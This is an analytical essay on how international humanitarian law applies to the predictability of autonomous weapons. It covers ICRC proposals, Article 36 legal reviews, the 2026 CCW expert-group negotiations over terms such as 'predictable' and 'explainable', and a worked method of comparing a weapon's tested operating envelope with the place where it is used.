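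An attacker might treat an 18% risk as expected civilian harm, to be weighed under the rule of proportionality against the value of destroying nine or ten tanks. The ICRC instead sees a failure of distinction when civilian vehicles foreseeably trigger strikes, and no military advantage can justify an indiscriminate attack. The ICRC's position is stronger when the way the weapon selects targets regularly causes mistakes, because the weapon is then aimed at the civilian vehicles too. It is less clear that a remote possibility of error makes an attack indiscriminate, since that reasoning would also condemn many attacks by human pilots.

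The ICRC says users must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" comply with IHL, which sounds like a demand for certainty, but elsewhere it asks them to predict effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty". It also limits the changes users must consider to reasonably foreseeable ones. Taken together, these passages require well-founded confidence that every reasonably foreseeable kind of strike would be lawful. A user may meet that standard without knowing which radar the munition will find, but not without knowing whether it also attacks weather radars.

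How much uncertainty is acceptable also depends on what other weapons are available. Article 57 requires all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons, and the ICRC concludes that a commander may have to use a weapon that allows human intervention if one is available and would reduce civilian harm. An autonomous munition that could be acceptable when a force has no other way of striking a radar could therefore be unacceptable if the force had a remotely piloted drone overhead.

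### Reviewing a weapon that is lawful only in some places

Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". A reviewer who finds one lawful use therefore still has to consider others. The ship's gun from the earlier example might pass review for use on the open sea but fail for use under an airliner's route, and the review has to record both results.

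The reviewer begins with the weapon's normal or expected use, including its targets, its surroundings and how people will supervise it. If the weapon is indiscriminate by nature, meaning that users cannot direct it at a specific military objective or limit its effects as IHL requires, the state may not use it at all. Otherwise the reviewer has to work out where its use would be lawful and set restrictions accordingly. For the gun, these might cover distance from air routes, which modes the crew may activate and who has to be watching. Commanders need to receive the restrictions in their orders, because the restrictions protect people only if commanders know about them. Even then, approval does not replace the commander's own judgement when using the weapon.

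The ICRC says a weapon passes the ban on inherently indiscriminate weapons only if it can be used lawfully in *all* the normal or expected circumstances. Whether a weapon passes therefore depends on how the state describes those circumstances. An army can get a munition through review by saying it is for open desert, which is acceptable if the army uses it only there. If the army later wants to use the munition in towns, the earlier approval does not cover that use. Article 36 applies to new methods of warfare as well as new weapons, so there is a good case that the state must review the munition again.

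The ICRC says that states must review a weapon again when a modification alters its function or effects, including when learning software changes how the weapon selects targets. This is hard to do if the software keeps learning during an attack. Several experts at SIPRI's workshop regarded such weapons as indiscriminate by nature. A few others thought that learning could make a weapon more reliable if states tested and reviewed the capability before deployment. Their argument would be strongest if testers could show that the software stays within fixed limits whatever it learns.

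Most of the experts wanted more attention to how armies use these weapons. Bruun and colleagues report that several said the ban on indiscriminate use does the "heavy lifting", because so much depends on how the weapon interacts with its surroundings. Article 36 requires legal reviews only from parties to the treaty, although many states regard reviews as good practice. It doesn't require parties to publish the results, so outsiders may never learn which places a reviewer considered.

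### Whether unpredictable weapons need their own ban

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for a treaty that would, among other things, prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose design or use prevents people from understanding, predicting and explaining how they function and what effects they will have. The ICRC says certain swarms and weapons with machine learning are likely examples. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the ICRC repeated the call after November's review conference.

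The ICRC bases its proposal partly on precedent. In 1907 states agreed on rules for naval contact mines, including a requirement that some become harmless once their users lose control of them. In 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons before any army had fielded them. The ICRC also believes a written rule would give developers and users clarity, since states now draw different conclusions from the same general principles.

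The opposing view is that existing law already deals with the problem. Article 51 forbids attacks with a weapon that users cannot direct or whose effects they cannot limit, whatever the cause. On this view, a separate test of predictability would only add another term to dispute. The ICRC itself says that rigorous legal reviews should already produce many of the limits it recommends. Bruun and colleagues report a related objection from several experts, who thought it difficult to condemn a weapon solely for being unpredictable when the acceptable level of unpredictability depends on where an army uses it. Experts agreed only on extreme cases, such as a weapon that attacks everything that moves.

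The objection is right that existing law already forbids a commander to launch a weapon whose effects she cannot anticipate. But the proposed ban also requires users to be able to explain the weapon. Articles 51 and 57 deal with targets, effects and precautions, and people can sometimes predict behaviour that they cannot explain, as Wood's dog handlers illustrate. A weapon with predictable effects but opaque workings could therefore pass the existing rules and fail the ICRC's. Supporters need to defend the explanation requirement on its own merits, for example by arguing that it helps reviewers find models that succeed for the wrong reasons.

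A ban could also stop development earlier and bind states that have never accepted Article 36, if they joined it. Deciding how much certainty is enough would still be difficult. The phrase "reasonable degree of certainty" would be as open to interpretation in a new treaty as it is now, unless states also agreed on what evidence a user must have.

### Who is responsible when nobody foresaw the strike

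According to Bruun and colleagues, states and experts seem to agree that an unintended strike does not violate IHL if it resulted from a malfunction or mistake that nobody intended or foresaw, and the attacking side took enough care to comply with the rules. How much care is enough remains unsettled, and states use "accident", "malfunction", "technical error" and "unintended engagement" without making clear whether the terms mean the same thing.

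An unforeseeable strike is excusable only if the commander had good reason to think she could foresee the weapon's effects. Suppose a loitering munition hits a bus. If she had taken all feasible precautions and a component failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed, the strike was probably an accident. If the legal review had limited the munition to desert and she sent it over a town, she cannot call the strike unforeseeable. If she knew that nobody could say what the munition might mistake for its target, she was at fault for launching it, which the ICRC compares to firing blindly.

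A violation of IHL is not automatically a war crime. Criminal courts generally must also establish what the accused knew or intended, and some of SIPRI's experts warned against applying those mental requirements to the ordinary rules on attacks. The Rome Statute, the treaty of the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders answerable for crimes that they should have known their forces were committing. But that rule covers crimes by people under their command, and a munition's error, such as misidentifying a bus, is not itself a crime.

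The state is easier to hold responsible, because Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes it answerable for everything that members of its armed forces do. But it owes compensation only if there was a violation. If everyone took proper care and the munition still struck the bus, the victims may have no claim under this rule. The same is true when an ordinary bomb goes astray. Critics of autonomous weapons fear that such cases will become more common, or that states will describe violations as accidents.

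Modern armies also divide the work of planning an attack. The United States argues that different people within a command may carry out different precautions, so an officer may decide whether a warning is feasible and a separate unit may deliver it. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that lawful use depends on being able to trace a weapon's operation and effects to the people responsible, but they find it unclear whether one person or several are responsible for using it.

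Suppose a tester knew the munition's model confused buses with missile launchers, and a planner knew that buses used the road, but neither told the commander. The armed force as a whole had enough information to foresee the strike, even though the commander did not. If investigators considered only what she knew, an armed force could reduce its responsibility by telling its commanders less.

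## Why states disagree about writing predictability into an agreement

States could settle some of these doubts by agreeing on what users of autonomous weapons must be able to foresee. They have worked on this mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch drafted "elements of an instrument" that might later become a treaty or something weaker. The group worked by consensus, so any of the convention's 128 parties could block any part of the text.

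Few delegations denied that an attacker has to assess a weapon's likely effects, but delegations disagreed about whether an agreement should also require the weapon itself to be predictable. The group's December 2025 draft did not contain the word, the summer 2026 drafts did, and the report the group adopted in September reportedly did not.

### The wording before September

The December draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the UN's group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS), refers to anticipating a weapon's effects in three places. It prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited, as required by IHL". It recommends that states ensure the weapon's effects can be "adequately anticipated and controlled" by those responsible for using it, for example by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of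 engagements. It also recommends testing and training so that people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects.

The recommendation on testing and training is on a list of things states should do "in addition to their legal obligations". In *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the group, the campaign Stop Killer Robots asked delegates to delete that phrase because it wanted the text to become legally binding.

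All three passages concern what people can anticipate, control or understand. By September the draft had a paragraph, 40(c), about the weapon itself. Under it, states were to ensure that autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets in a predictable and reliable way, and that their functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable. Delegates read parts of this wording aloud on the morning of 2 September, as transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The UN makes these transcripts with speech recognition and does not treat them as official records, so small differences in wording may be errors.

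In den Bosch told the delegates that he had removed "adequate" from the paragraph because some found it ambiguous, and that he had extended predictability to cover the weapon's effects as well as its operation. Both changes made the paragraph stricter. The second matters for weapons that work reliably but have unpredictable effects, such as landmines.

### The case for naming the terms

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the paragraph. Elsewhere, the draft required people to determine from a weapon's anticipated effects that its use would comply with IHL. Pakistan argued that they can do this only if the system is predictable enough for them to anticipate its behaviour, and that their determination is meaningful only if the system is reliable, meaning that it consistently behaves as anticipated. The draft also called for individual accountability and effective investigations, and Pakistan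 said that neither is possible after a strike without traceability and explainability. Brazil grouped the four terms in the same way.

The ICRC called the four terms "bridging concepts" that help users comply with IHL. It also pointed to a precedent in the CCW's protocol on mines, which restates the general rules of IHL and then adds restrictions specific to mines. Ireland noted that this protocol even contains engineering parameters. Ireland wanted the four terms in the text so that later negotiators could take them up.

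That afternoon Ukraine, which is fighting a war, supported keeping predictability and reliability. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said any responsible user would want both, so the paragraph reflected "ordinary common sense". Peru wanted to keep all four terms. Mexico also defended the paragraph, saying it made the text more legally consistent and provided a basis for human control and accountability.

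Pakistan's argument shows that users need a basis for anticipating a weapon's effects, but not that an agreement has to use the word "predictable". A delegate from Utrecht University, speaking also for the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security, suggested writing the substance into several paragraphs instead of listing labels such as "predictable" in one. On this view, a ban on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate already requires predictability, and the paragraphs on testing and biased data already address reliability. A new sentence on keeping operational logs would cover traceability. The group could then delete paragraph 40(c) and still achieve most of its purpose.

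This is a sensible way to draft, but it works only if the other paragraphs stay in the text. On the same day, Israel asked the group to delete "anticipated" from the ban, which would then have covered only weapons whose effects users cannot limit.

### Four objections

Russia objected that it was unclear exactly what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how states would apply them. Its delegate said that Russia would help to define the terms but could not accept them undefined. The United Arab Emirates also said that there was no agreed definition. These objections were reasonable, since the ICRC and Holland Michel define predictability differently, and a weapon can satisfy one definition and fail the other, but the group could have chosen between them. A definition probably would not have satisfied Russia. At a preparatory meeting the following week, recorded in the United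 Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that it saw no convincing arguments for any additional restrictions on these weapons.

The United Kingdom observed that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, although engineers and governments use them widely. It wanted to keep "predictable" but put "sufficiently" in front of it. It also wanted to merge "traceable" into "explainable", because traceability in this field means being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output, rather than to trace a weapon back to the person responsible.

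The United States and Israel were more concerned that the paragraph would create new law. The American delegate said that IHL contains no "abstract requirement to understand the weapon system" and offered to work with some of the terms if the text tied them to existing rules. The United States proposed an alternative that omitted the other three terms and called for states to test weapons to assess their reliability, so that people could understand them and use them in compliance with the rules on attack.

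Israel argued that IHL requires reasonable efforts to assess the expected collateral damage from the information available. Its delegate said that the unexpected often happens in battle, and that a demand for predictable effects might suggest more certainty than the law requires. Israel is right that legality depends on the attacker's assessment and not merely on the result. This is a good objection to an unqualified "predictable", but a weaker one to the ban, which required users to anticipate effects only as far as IHL does. An attacker who cannot anticipate what a weapon will do cannot make the assessment that Israel accepts.

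China objected on grounds of sovereignty. It wanted to delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" out of respect for states' different circumstances and military contexts. But it did not ask to delete "reliable", and a duty to field only reliable weapons would interfere with national weapons programmes about as much as the requirements it opposed.

The critics were therefore objecting to different words, as their requests on 2 September show.

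| State | Predictable | Reliable | Explainable | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Delete | No objection raised | Delete | Delete |
| Russia | Define first | No objection raised | Define first | Define first |
| United States | Absent from its alternative | Keep, as something that tests assess | Absent from its alternative | Absent from its alternative |
| Israel | Keep for the weapon's functions, with "sufficiently"; delete for its effects | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Delete | Delete |
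| India | Open to it, with a qualifier | Open to it, with a qualifier | Reservations | Reservations |
| United Kingdom | Keep, with "sufficiently" | Keep | Keep | Merge with "explainable" |
| France | Keep, with "adequately" | Keep | Keep, with "adequately" | Keep, with "adequately" |

States disagreed least about reliability, probably because armed forces already measure it. A state that accepts the word "predictable" will also face questions about how much its commanders could foresee each time they used a weapon.

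### Sufficient for what?

Turkey gave the clearest reason for qualifying the word "predictable". Its delegate said the word, if read literally, could require a guarantee that no one can give for any complex system, whether or not a human operates it. The delegate also said absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for learning systems. France added that total explainability may be neither possible nor necessary. Australia, Singapore and Japan also asked to add "adequately" or "sufficiently".

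Lawyers interpret a text partly by looking at how it has changed. If a chair removes "adequately" from a draft, a lawyer may later argue that the drafters meant to require more than adequate predictability. Turkey's literal reading may therefore be reasonable in law, even if it seems strained to engineers, who treat predictability as a matter of degree.

Australia also proposed that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement and to keep its functioning and effects in compliance with IHL. This largely addresses the British point about legal meaning, because the term would take its meaning from existing rules. But the standard is partly circular, because a weapon would be predictable enough if its users could comply with IHL, which they already have to do, and IHL does not quantify how much foresight that takes. The main gain would be that the people who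 design and buy the weapon would have to consider whether it was predictable enough before a commander did.

A qualified version seems to have come fairly close to acceptance. Israel, India and Turkey all objected to the paragraph but were willing to work with "sufficiently" or "adequately" predictable. China and Russia were the main opponents of the word "predictable" itself, and the United States opposed it more conditionally. Because decisions required consensus, their opposition was enough to block it.

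### What the group adopted

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September, with the disputed terms in paragraph 39. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he told delegates that he had kept the terms because many states attached great importance to them, and had added an explanation of what each one required. He also changed the opening of the paragraph so that states would ensure only that people *can* understand the weapon, because "an understanding is difficult to ensure".

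France, Canada and South Korea were ready to accept the draft as it stood. According to the UN transcript of that afternoon, Chile would join a consensus but regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three terms. Norway called the draft a "razor-thin landing zone" and warned it would struggle to support anything weaker.

The text did become weaker. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, reports that the adopted version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, and that the group also removed references to design and development and to ethical considerations. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening widely supported provisions, but does not say which state had the four terms removed. At the preparatory meeting, Austria's delegate similarly complained that a few delegations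 had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to it. According to in den Bosch's summary at the preparatory meeting, the measures to reduce risk are based on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood".

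Some states read even the surviving text narrowly. Before the adoption, Turkey stated that the elements create no new legal obligations and that their references to control and human judgement set no standard beyond existing IHL (United Nations transcript, 4 September).

### One munition under both duties

The Harpy, a loitering munition that attacks radars whose signals are in its library, shows how a duty to make a weapon's effects understandable differs from a duty to make the weapon predictable.

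A state can meet the first duty fairly easily by testing the munition and teaching its users what it will attack and what it cannot detect. The second duty is also easy to meet for the munition's functioning, because engineers can read the library. It is harder to meet for the munition's effects, because no one can say beforehand which radar it will strike. A strict reader of the August wording could therefore reject the Harpy even over empty desert. If the wording were "sufficiently predictable", the Harpy would probably pass over desert, where every likely strike would be acceptable, but it might fail over a town.

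Now suppose the manufacturer replaces the library with a trained model that recognises radar vehicles from the air. In trials over dry ground, to use invented numbers, the model mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for radar vehicles. Over snow, the rate varies between 1% and 20% from one trial to the next, and the testers cannot find out why. In a snowy valley with 50 civilian trucks, the model could misidentify, on average, anywhere from one truck every two missions to ten trucks every mission.

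The state could meet a duty to make the munition understandable by printing these results in the manual and training its operators to read them. The operators would then understand the munition's limitations quite well, including that nobody knows how it will behave over snow. But a warning would not make the munition predictable, so to meet a duty of predictability, the state would have to correct the model or forbid using the munition over snow.

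Existing law would still forbid a commander who has read the manual from launching the munition over that valley. But the civilians there would depend on her reading the warning, remembering it and obeying it when she may have no other munition available. A duty of predictability would make designers and purchasers deal with the problem years earlier, so removing the references to design and development probably matters as much as removing the four terms.

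In one respect, a duty of understanding can require more than predictability, because the sergeant who launches a munition may not understand it even if its engineers can predict what it will do. The December draft addressed this by recommending training for operators and the chain of command, so that they understand the weapon. The phrase "can be understood" is looser, because a state might claim to have complied if its engineers could explain the munition, even if no one had explained it to the sergeant.

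### The mandate until 2028

Human Rights Watch reports that by September, 76 states supported negotiating binding rules, including 70 parties to the CCW, a majority of its members. Austria told the preparatory meeting that another mandate only to deliberate would resolve nothing. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion.

The Review Conference in November 2026 chose a course between the two. The further two years that Anews reported came with a mandate to develop an instrument by 2028, but the conference did not decide whether the instrument would be a protocol that binds the states that join it or a non-binding political document.

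That choice will affect the wording. Much of the September dispute was about whether a phrase created a legal duty, and Portugal had argued that delegations had more room to compromise because they were not negotiating a treaty. States that resist "predictable" in a protocol might therefore accept it in a political declaration, where it would have less effect. The expert group recommended its elements "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so delegations can propose the four terms again, but they will need the agreement of the states that opposed them in September.

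## What a user must know about the system and the place

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) hold that users of an autonomous weapon must be reasonably certain of its effects in the specific environment of use. To reach that certainty, users need to understand the weapon and the environment and foresee how the two will interact. The interaction is easy to overlook because neither the weapon's manual nor an intelligence briefing on the environment covers it.

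### What to know about the weapon

The user needs to know the target profile in enough detail to list what else would match it. She cannot work that out from a label such as "armoured vehicles". For a munition that hunts radars, she needs to know what is in the signal library and when it was last updated.

Sensor limits include what the weapon cannot detect at all. The Harpy, for example, cannot detect people standing beside the radar it attacks. Cameras work poorly in smoke, cloud and darkness. Boulanin and colleagues also expect users to know the type and number of munitions the weapon can deliver, which affects how many people near a target are at risk.

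Testers usually find some of a weapon's failure modes, and users need these described in plain terms, such as "confuses buses with missile launchers when it sees them from behind". Users also need to know if the model relies on a target's usual surroundings, like the churned mud around the self-propelled guns. Finally, they need to know what the weapon does when something goes wrong, such as whether it stops, destroys itself or flies to a set place if it strays outside its area.

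A trained model typically gives each object a confidence score, and the weapon strikes only if the score passes a threshold. The ICRC asks what it would mean for reliability if a self-driving car's software identified an object as "89% stop sign", and whether the figure should have to be 99.9%. A user can treat the score as the chance of being right only if testers have checked that about 89 out of 100 objects with that score are stop signs. Even then, the score is reliable only where stop signs are about as common as they were in the test.

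A user therefore learns more from the threshold and the error rates testers measured at it than from the score. With a higher threshold, the weapon strikes fewer civilian vehicles but misses more military ones. Self-driving cars involve the same trade-off. The ICRC notes that some have braked for nonexistent hazards, while in a fatal accident in 2018 a car failed to identify a pedestrian and did not brake.

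This information applies to only one version of the software. USD(R&E), the research and engineering office of the U.S. Defense Department, says that fixed test configurations are disappearing because developers design machine-learning systems to keep changing. The user should be able to check that the version number on the munition matches the one in the test report. If they differ, the test results may no longer apply.

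### What to know about the place

Boulanin and colleagues describe an environment by four characteristics. Its predictability depends on the size of the area, the presence of civilians and how much might change during the attack. Observability is how well users can assess the area beforehand and keep watching it afterwards. Controllability is how far they can keep civilians out, and adversarial character is how far an enemy can interfere.

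These ratings depend on more specific facts. The most important is who and what is present, including civilians, friendly troops, anything that might match the target profile and anything near a likely target. Weather and terrain affect what the sensors detect and how far a blast carries. A user can know much more in advance about a satellite's surroundings than about an underwater drone's. HCSS (2025), a Dutch think tank, notes that underwater drones must cope with currents, salinity and the noise of ships and marine life, while satellites follow predictable orbits despite some uncertainty about debris.

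Jamming can cut the link a person uses to supervise the weapon. False navigation signals can be worse, because a weapon that miscalculates its own position may also miscalculate where its permitted area ends. An enemy can also cause the recognition model to misidentify objects. The ICRC cites research in which a few small stickers made image-recognition software classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. It says users in a war should assume the enemy is constantly trying such tricks.

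The environment also includes other machines. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that groups of autonomous systems can have vulnerabilities that testers would miss by examining one system alone. *The UK's AI Principles*, a training tool, has project teams describe the type of mission, the characteristics of the users and the time pressure they will be under.

Facts about the place go out of date at different speeds. A map of the hills stays accurate for years, a weather report for hours and a count of the cars on a road perhaps for minutes. A building's legal status can change just as quickly. The user therefore needs to know how old each piece of information is and how soon it is likely to be out of date.

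### One weapon, two areas and a change in the weather

A hypothetical weapon searches for military vehicles and engages 90% of those it meets, along with 1% of the civilian vehicles it meets. Around an army depot with 20 military and 400 civilian vehicles, it would strike an average of 18 military and 4 civilian vehicles. In a market town that most of the troops have left, with 2 military and 400 civilian vehicles, it would still strike an average of 4 civilian vehicles but only 1.8 military ones. If it rained at the depot and wet surfaces raised the civilian error rate from 1% to 3%, the average number of civilian vehicles struck there would rise from 4 to 12.

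| Situation | Military vehicles struck | Civilian vehicles struck | Share of strikes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot, dry | 18 | 4 | 4 of 22, or 18% |
| Market town, dry | 1.8 | 4 | 4 of 5.8, or 69% |
| Depot, rain | 18 | 12 | 12 of 30, or 40% |

A user who had only the test report would know the 90% and 1% figures but could not tell that the weapon would do far worse in the market town. If she had only a traffic survey, she would know how many vehicles there were but not how many the weapon would strike. Even with both, if nobody had told her how rain affects the model, she would expect 18% of the strikes at the depot to be wrong when 40% would be wrong in rain.

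The calculation assumes that the vehicle counts are correct, that the tested rates hold for this traffic and that rain does not affect the 90%. It also assumes that the weapon has enough munitions and encounters each vehicle only once. The last assumption fails if the weapon circles over the same traffic. If it assessed each car three times and its errors were independent, the chance of striking a given civilian car would rise from 1% to about 3%, the same as in the rain.

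The results are averages, so the number of wrong strikes will vary from one mission to the next. If the errors are independent, the chance that a mission at the dry depot has no wrong strikes is 0.99 to the 400th power, or about 2%. If the errors are correlated, missions with no wrong strikes would be more common, but the bad missions would have more wrong strikes.

A user can also set a maximum error rate and work out where the weapon would meet it. Let *h* be the share of military vehicles that the weapon engages, *f* the share of civilian vehicles that it engages, and *r* the number of civilian vehicles for each military one. The share of strikes that are wrong is then *fr* / (*fr* + *h*). To keep it at or below 10%, *r* must be no more than *h* / (9*f*), which is 10 in dry weather and about 3 in rain. The depot has 20 civilian vehicles for each military one, so the weapon would exceed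 the 10% limit there in either weather. The law sets no such percentage, and 10% could easily be too high. But a planner can use the formula to turn test results into a maximum ratio of civilian to military vehicles, which a reconnaissance flight can check.

### The operating envelope

A weapon system's operating envelope is the range of conditions for which there is evidence that it performs as stated. Outside that range the weapon may still work well, but the user has no grounds for relying on it. For example, a user can account for the effect of rain only if someone has tested the weapon in rain.

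Makers of self-driving cars use a similar idea, the operational design domain. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes the operational domain, which is the terrain, weather and traffic in which vehicles travel, from the design domain, which is the part of it where engineers designed a particular vehicle to operate safely. A delivery robot's design domain might be dry pavements in daylight. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that without a definition of this domain, the people who deploy an AI system cannot know under what conditions it will stop behaving as intended.

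Armed forces have begun to adopt the term. According to *Implementing dependable AI in defence*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, the UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) calls for AI systems to perform reliably within their operational design domain and for their performance to be monitored continuously.

A weapon's operating envelope covers only the conditions in which there is evidence that it works, and these may be narrower than the design domain its engineers intended. If a manufacturer designs a munition for all weather but tests it only on dry days, rain is inside the design domain but outside the operating envelope. A commander who relies on the manufacturer's brochure may not notice the difference.

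An envelope can also have gaps, because a place can be within the tested range on every feature and still have an untested combination of them, such as low sun on a wet road. Suppose five features matter, such as rain, light, background, vehicle type and viewing angle, and each has four levels. That makes 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. Testers who start from one standard case and vary one feature at a time will try only 16 of them.

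Engineers normally fill such gaps by interpolation. If a gun works at 0°C and at 30°C, they assume it will work at 15°C. USD(R&E) says this is feasible only if engineers can describe the performance envelope, which is difficult for machine learning because it lacks an underlying theory. The warning is fair, though a model's average performance over thousands of images will usually change more gradually than its answer to any one image as conditions change. Interpolating from light and heavy rain to moderate rain is therefore a reasonable first guess, but extrapolating from rain to snow is much harder to defend.

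### Comparing a place with the tests

To find out whether a place is within the envelope, someone has to characterise the place, which means describing the features that affect the weapon's behaviour and the consequences of a strike. They must choose the features, measure them, compare them with the tested range and decide what to do about any gaps.

*Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (2024) describes a method of choosing features for a system that detects intruding drones. Experts in the field write scenarios that together should cover all the conditions in which the system must operate. Each scenario specifies the environmental conditions, the moving objects, such as drones and birds, and the fixed scenery, such as the landscape and the sun. It also specifies details of each element, such as the type of drone or the sun's position.

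The user of a weapon must also know about features of the place that don't affect recognition, because a strike can do harm even if recognition is perfect. For example, if the target is a tank on a road, the distance from the road to the nearest house affects who will be hurt when the munition explodes.

No list of features can be complete. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) states that nobody can enumerate every driving situation and proposes that tests instead cover all the essential scenarios in the original design. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) suggests a similar approach for military AI. Testers would declare the conditions in which a system is to operate, test a structured sample of them, and claim coverage only of what they had declared. This keeps testers from overstating their coverage, but the coverage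 figure will be just as high if nobody thought to declare a relevant condition, such as snow.

Measurements come from sources such as aerial images, weather reports and patrols. Each measurement should have a date and a margin of error. If the survey at the depot could only narrow the number of civilian vehicles to between 300 and 500, the user should expect 3 to 5 wrong strikes in dry weather.

The next table compares an invented valley with the conditions in which testers tried an invented munition.

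| Feature | Conditions in the tests | The valley this afternoon | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Dry soil and grass | Dry soil | No gap |
| Rain | None or light | Heavy showers likely after 15:00 | End the attack before 15:00 |
| Civilian vehicles | Cars, vans and buses | The same, plus tractors with raised loaders | Exclude the farm tracks |
| Satellite navigation | Undisturbed | Enemy jammer on the ridge | Do not launch unless the weapon can keep to its area without it |
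| Nearest houses | Outside the scope of the tests | 40 metres from the road | Exclude that stretch of road |

The user can close some gaps by changing the time or the area, but others require more tests, closer supervision or a different weapon. The jammer matters most in this valley because the other decisions depend on the munition calculating its own position correctly. Excluding the farm tracks, for example, won't protect anyone if the weapon miscalculates where the tracks are.

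In *A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues propose grading the knowledge behind each risk estimate as strong, medium or weak. A low probability of erroneous targeting that rests on weak knowledge could then count as equal to a higher probability that rests on strong knowledge. This would discourage users from accepting a gap in their knowledge because the risk seems small, or from treating an untested condition as safe.

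But their illustrative probability bands are too wide for this use. The lowest band runs from 0 to 20%, so it includes error rates of both 1% and 3% for each civilian vehicle, even though the higher rate means three times as many wrong strikes at the depot. A user would need much narrower bands, or would have to grade the probability of a wrong strike over the whole mission.

### What limits achieve and what they cost

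Even a careful comparison is only as current as the last observation of the place. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the lawfulness of an attack depends on whether the user's assumptions about the target and its surroundings remain valid after activation. Users can reduce the scope for unforeseen events by limiting the area, duration, type of target and number of engagements, but each limit also reduces the military advantage of autonomy.

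**Area.** A smaller area is easier to survey and keep under observation. But if military and civilian vehicles are evenly mixed at the depot, halving the area halves both kinds of strike, to 9 military and 2 civilian, so 18% of the strikes are still wrong. The user does better if she knows where the military vehicles are concentrated. Suppose 15 of them and only 100 civilian vehicles are near the main gate. If she limits the weapon to that area, it should strike 13.5 military vehicles and 1 civilian one, so about 7% of its strikes will be wrong. However, the weapon won't strike military vehicles elsewhere, and she has to find out roughly where her targets are. One of the main reasons for using such a weapon is that the user doesn't need to know this.

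A time limit on the search restricts how outdated the user's information can become, but the user should measure its age from the last reliable observation, not from launch. If a reconnaissance image is 30 minutes old at launch, the flight takes another 30 minutes and the munition then searches for two hours, the image will be three hours old by the end. A shorter search leaves less time for buses to arrive or rain to begin, but it is also easier for the enemy to wait out. A radar crew that expects the munition to leave after 20 minutes can switch off the radar until then. If the munition could stay for hours, the crew may keep the radar off for that whole time, which helps the attacker even if the munition never strikes.

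**Type of target.** If the target profile covers only objects that are military by nature, the user has to foresee fewer changes in a target's status. Suppose the user at the dry depot restricts the weapon to tracked armoured vehicles, so that it engages only 50% of the military vehicles but just 0.1% of the civilian ones. It should then strike 10 military vehicles and 0.4 civilian ones, so about 4% of its strikes will hit civilian vehicles. But it will not strike 8 military vehicles, probably including supply trucks, that it would have struck without the restriction. An enemy who learns of the restriction can also move more of its equipment in ordinary trucks.

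**Number of engagements.** A cap on strikes limits the damage if the user's knowledge is wrong, and means someone must look again before authorising more. It does not improve that knowledge. With a cap of two strikes, the expected number of wrong ones falls to about 0.4 at the dry depot and 1.4 in the market town. The share that are wrong stays the same, and the weapon destroys, on average, fewer than two of the depot's 20 military vehicles. A low cap on a ship's defensive gun could be disastrous, because the enemy would only have to fire one more missile than the cap allowed.

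Users can also change the place of use to suit what they know about the weapon. At sea and in the air, forces can declare an exclusion zone for civilian ships and aircraft and enforce it. On land, they can use barriers, signs and spoken warnings. Forces that take these measures lose the element of surprise and need people to enforce them, and the user still has a duty to judge the attack. Boulanin and colleagues also note that fences and warning signs around landmines did not effectively reduce the risk to civilians.

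The dispute over whether IHL requires human judgement also affects how long such limits will be necessary. At the workshop behind the report by Boulanin and colleagues, some experts thought more sophisticated weapons would eventually need less user control during an attack, while others thought better technology would not remove the need. Both groups agreed on three kinds of control: over how the weapon is set up, over the environment, and through human supervision. Boulanin and colleagues expect users will need to combine all three in most circumstances.

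The vehicle example supports part of each view. If engineers cut the weapon's civilian error rate tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the expected number of civilian vehicles it strikes in the market town falls from 4 to 0.4, a large gain. But the weapon is expected to strike only 1.8 military vehicles there, so 18% of its strikes still hit civilian vehicles, the same share as with the original weapon at the depot. Better technology makes the weapon acceptable in more places, but the user still has to know whether hers is one of them.

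### Where users know least about civilians

Boulanin and colleagues consider populated areas the hardest case. If targets are among many civilians and circumstances change quickly, they say, a user cannot foresee the effects of an attack from planning assumptions alone. Shorter searches, smaller areas and real-time supervision would have to make up for the loss of predictability. But an enemy may jam the link that supervision depends on, leaving only the limits the user set before launch.

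Information about civilians is likely to be poorest where people are under cover, on the move or in territory the attacker cannot observe for long. An overhead camera can show how many trucks there are but may not show whether soldiers or a family are inside, and it cannot show who is in a cellar. Population figures from before the war can be too high or too low. A town may have emptied in a week and partly filled again when residents came back for their belongings.

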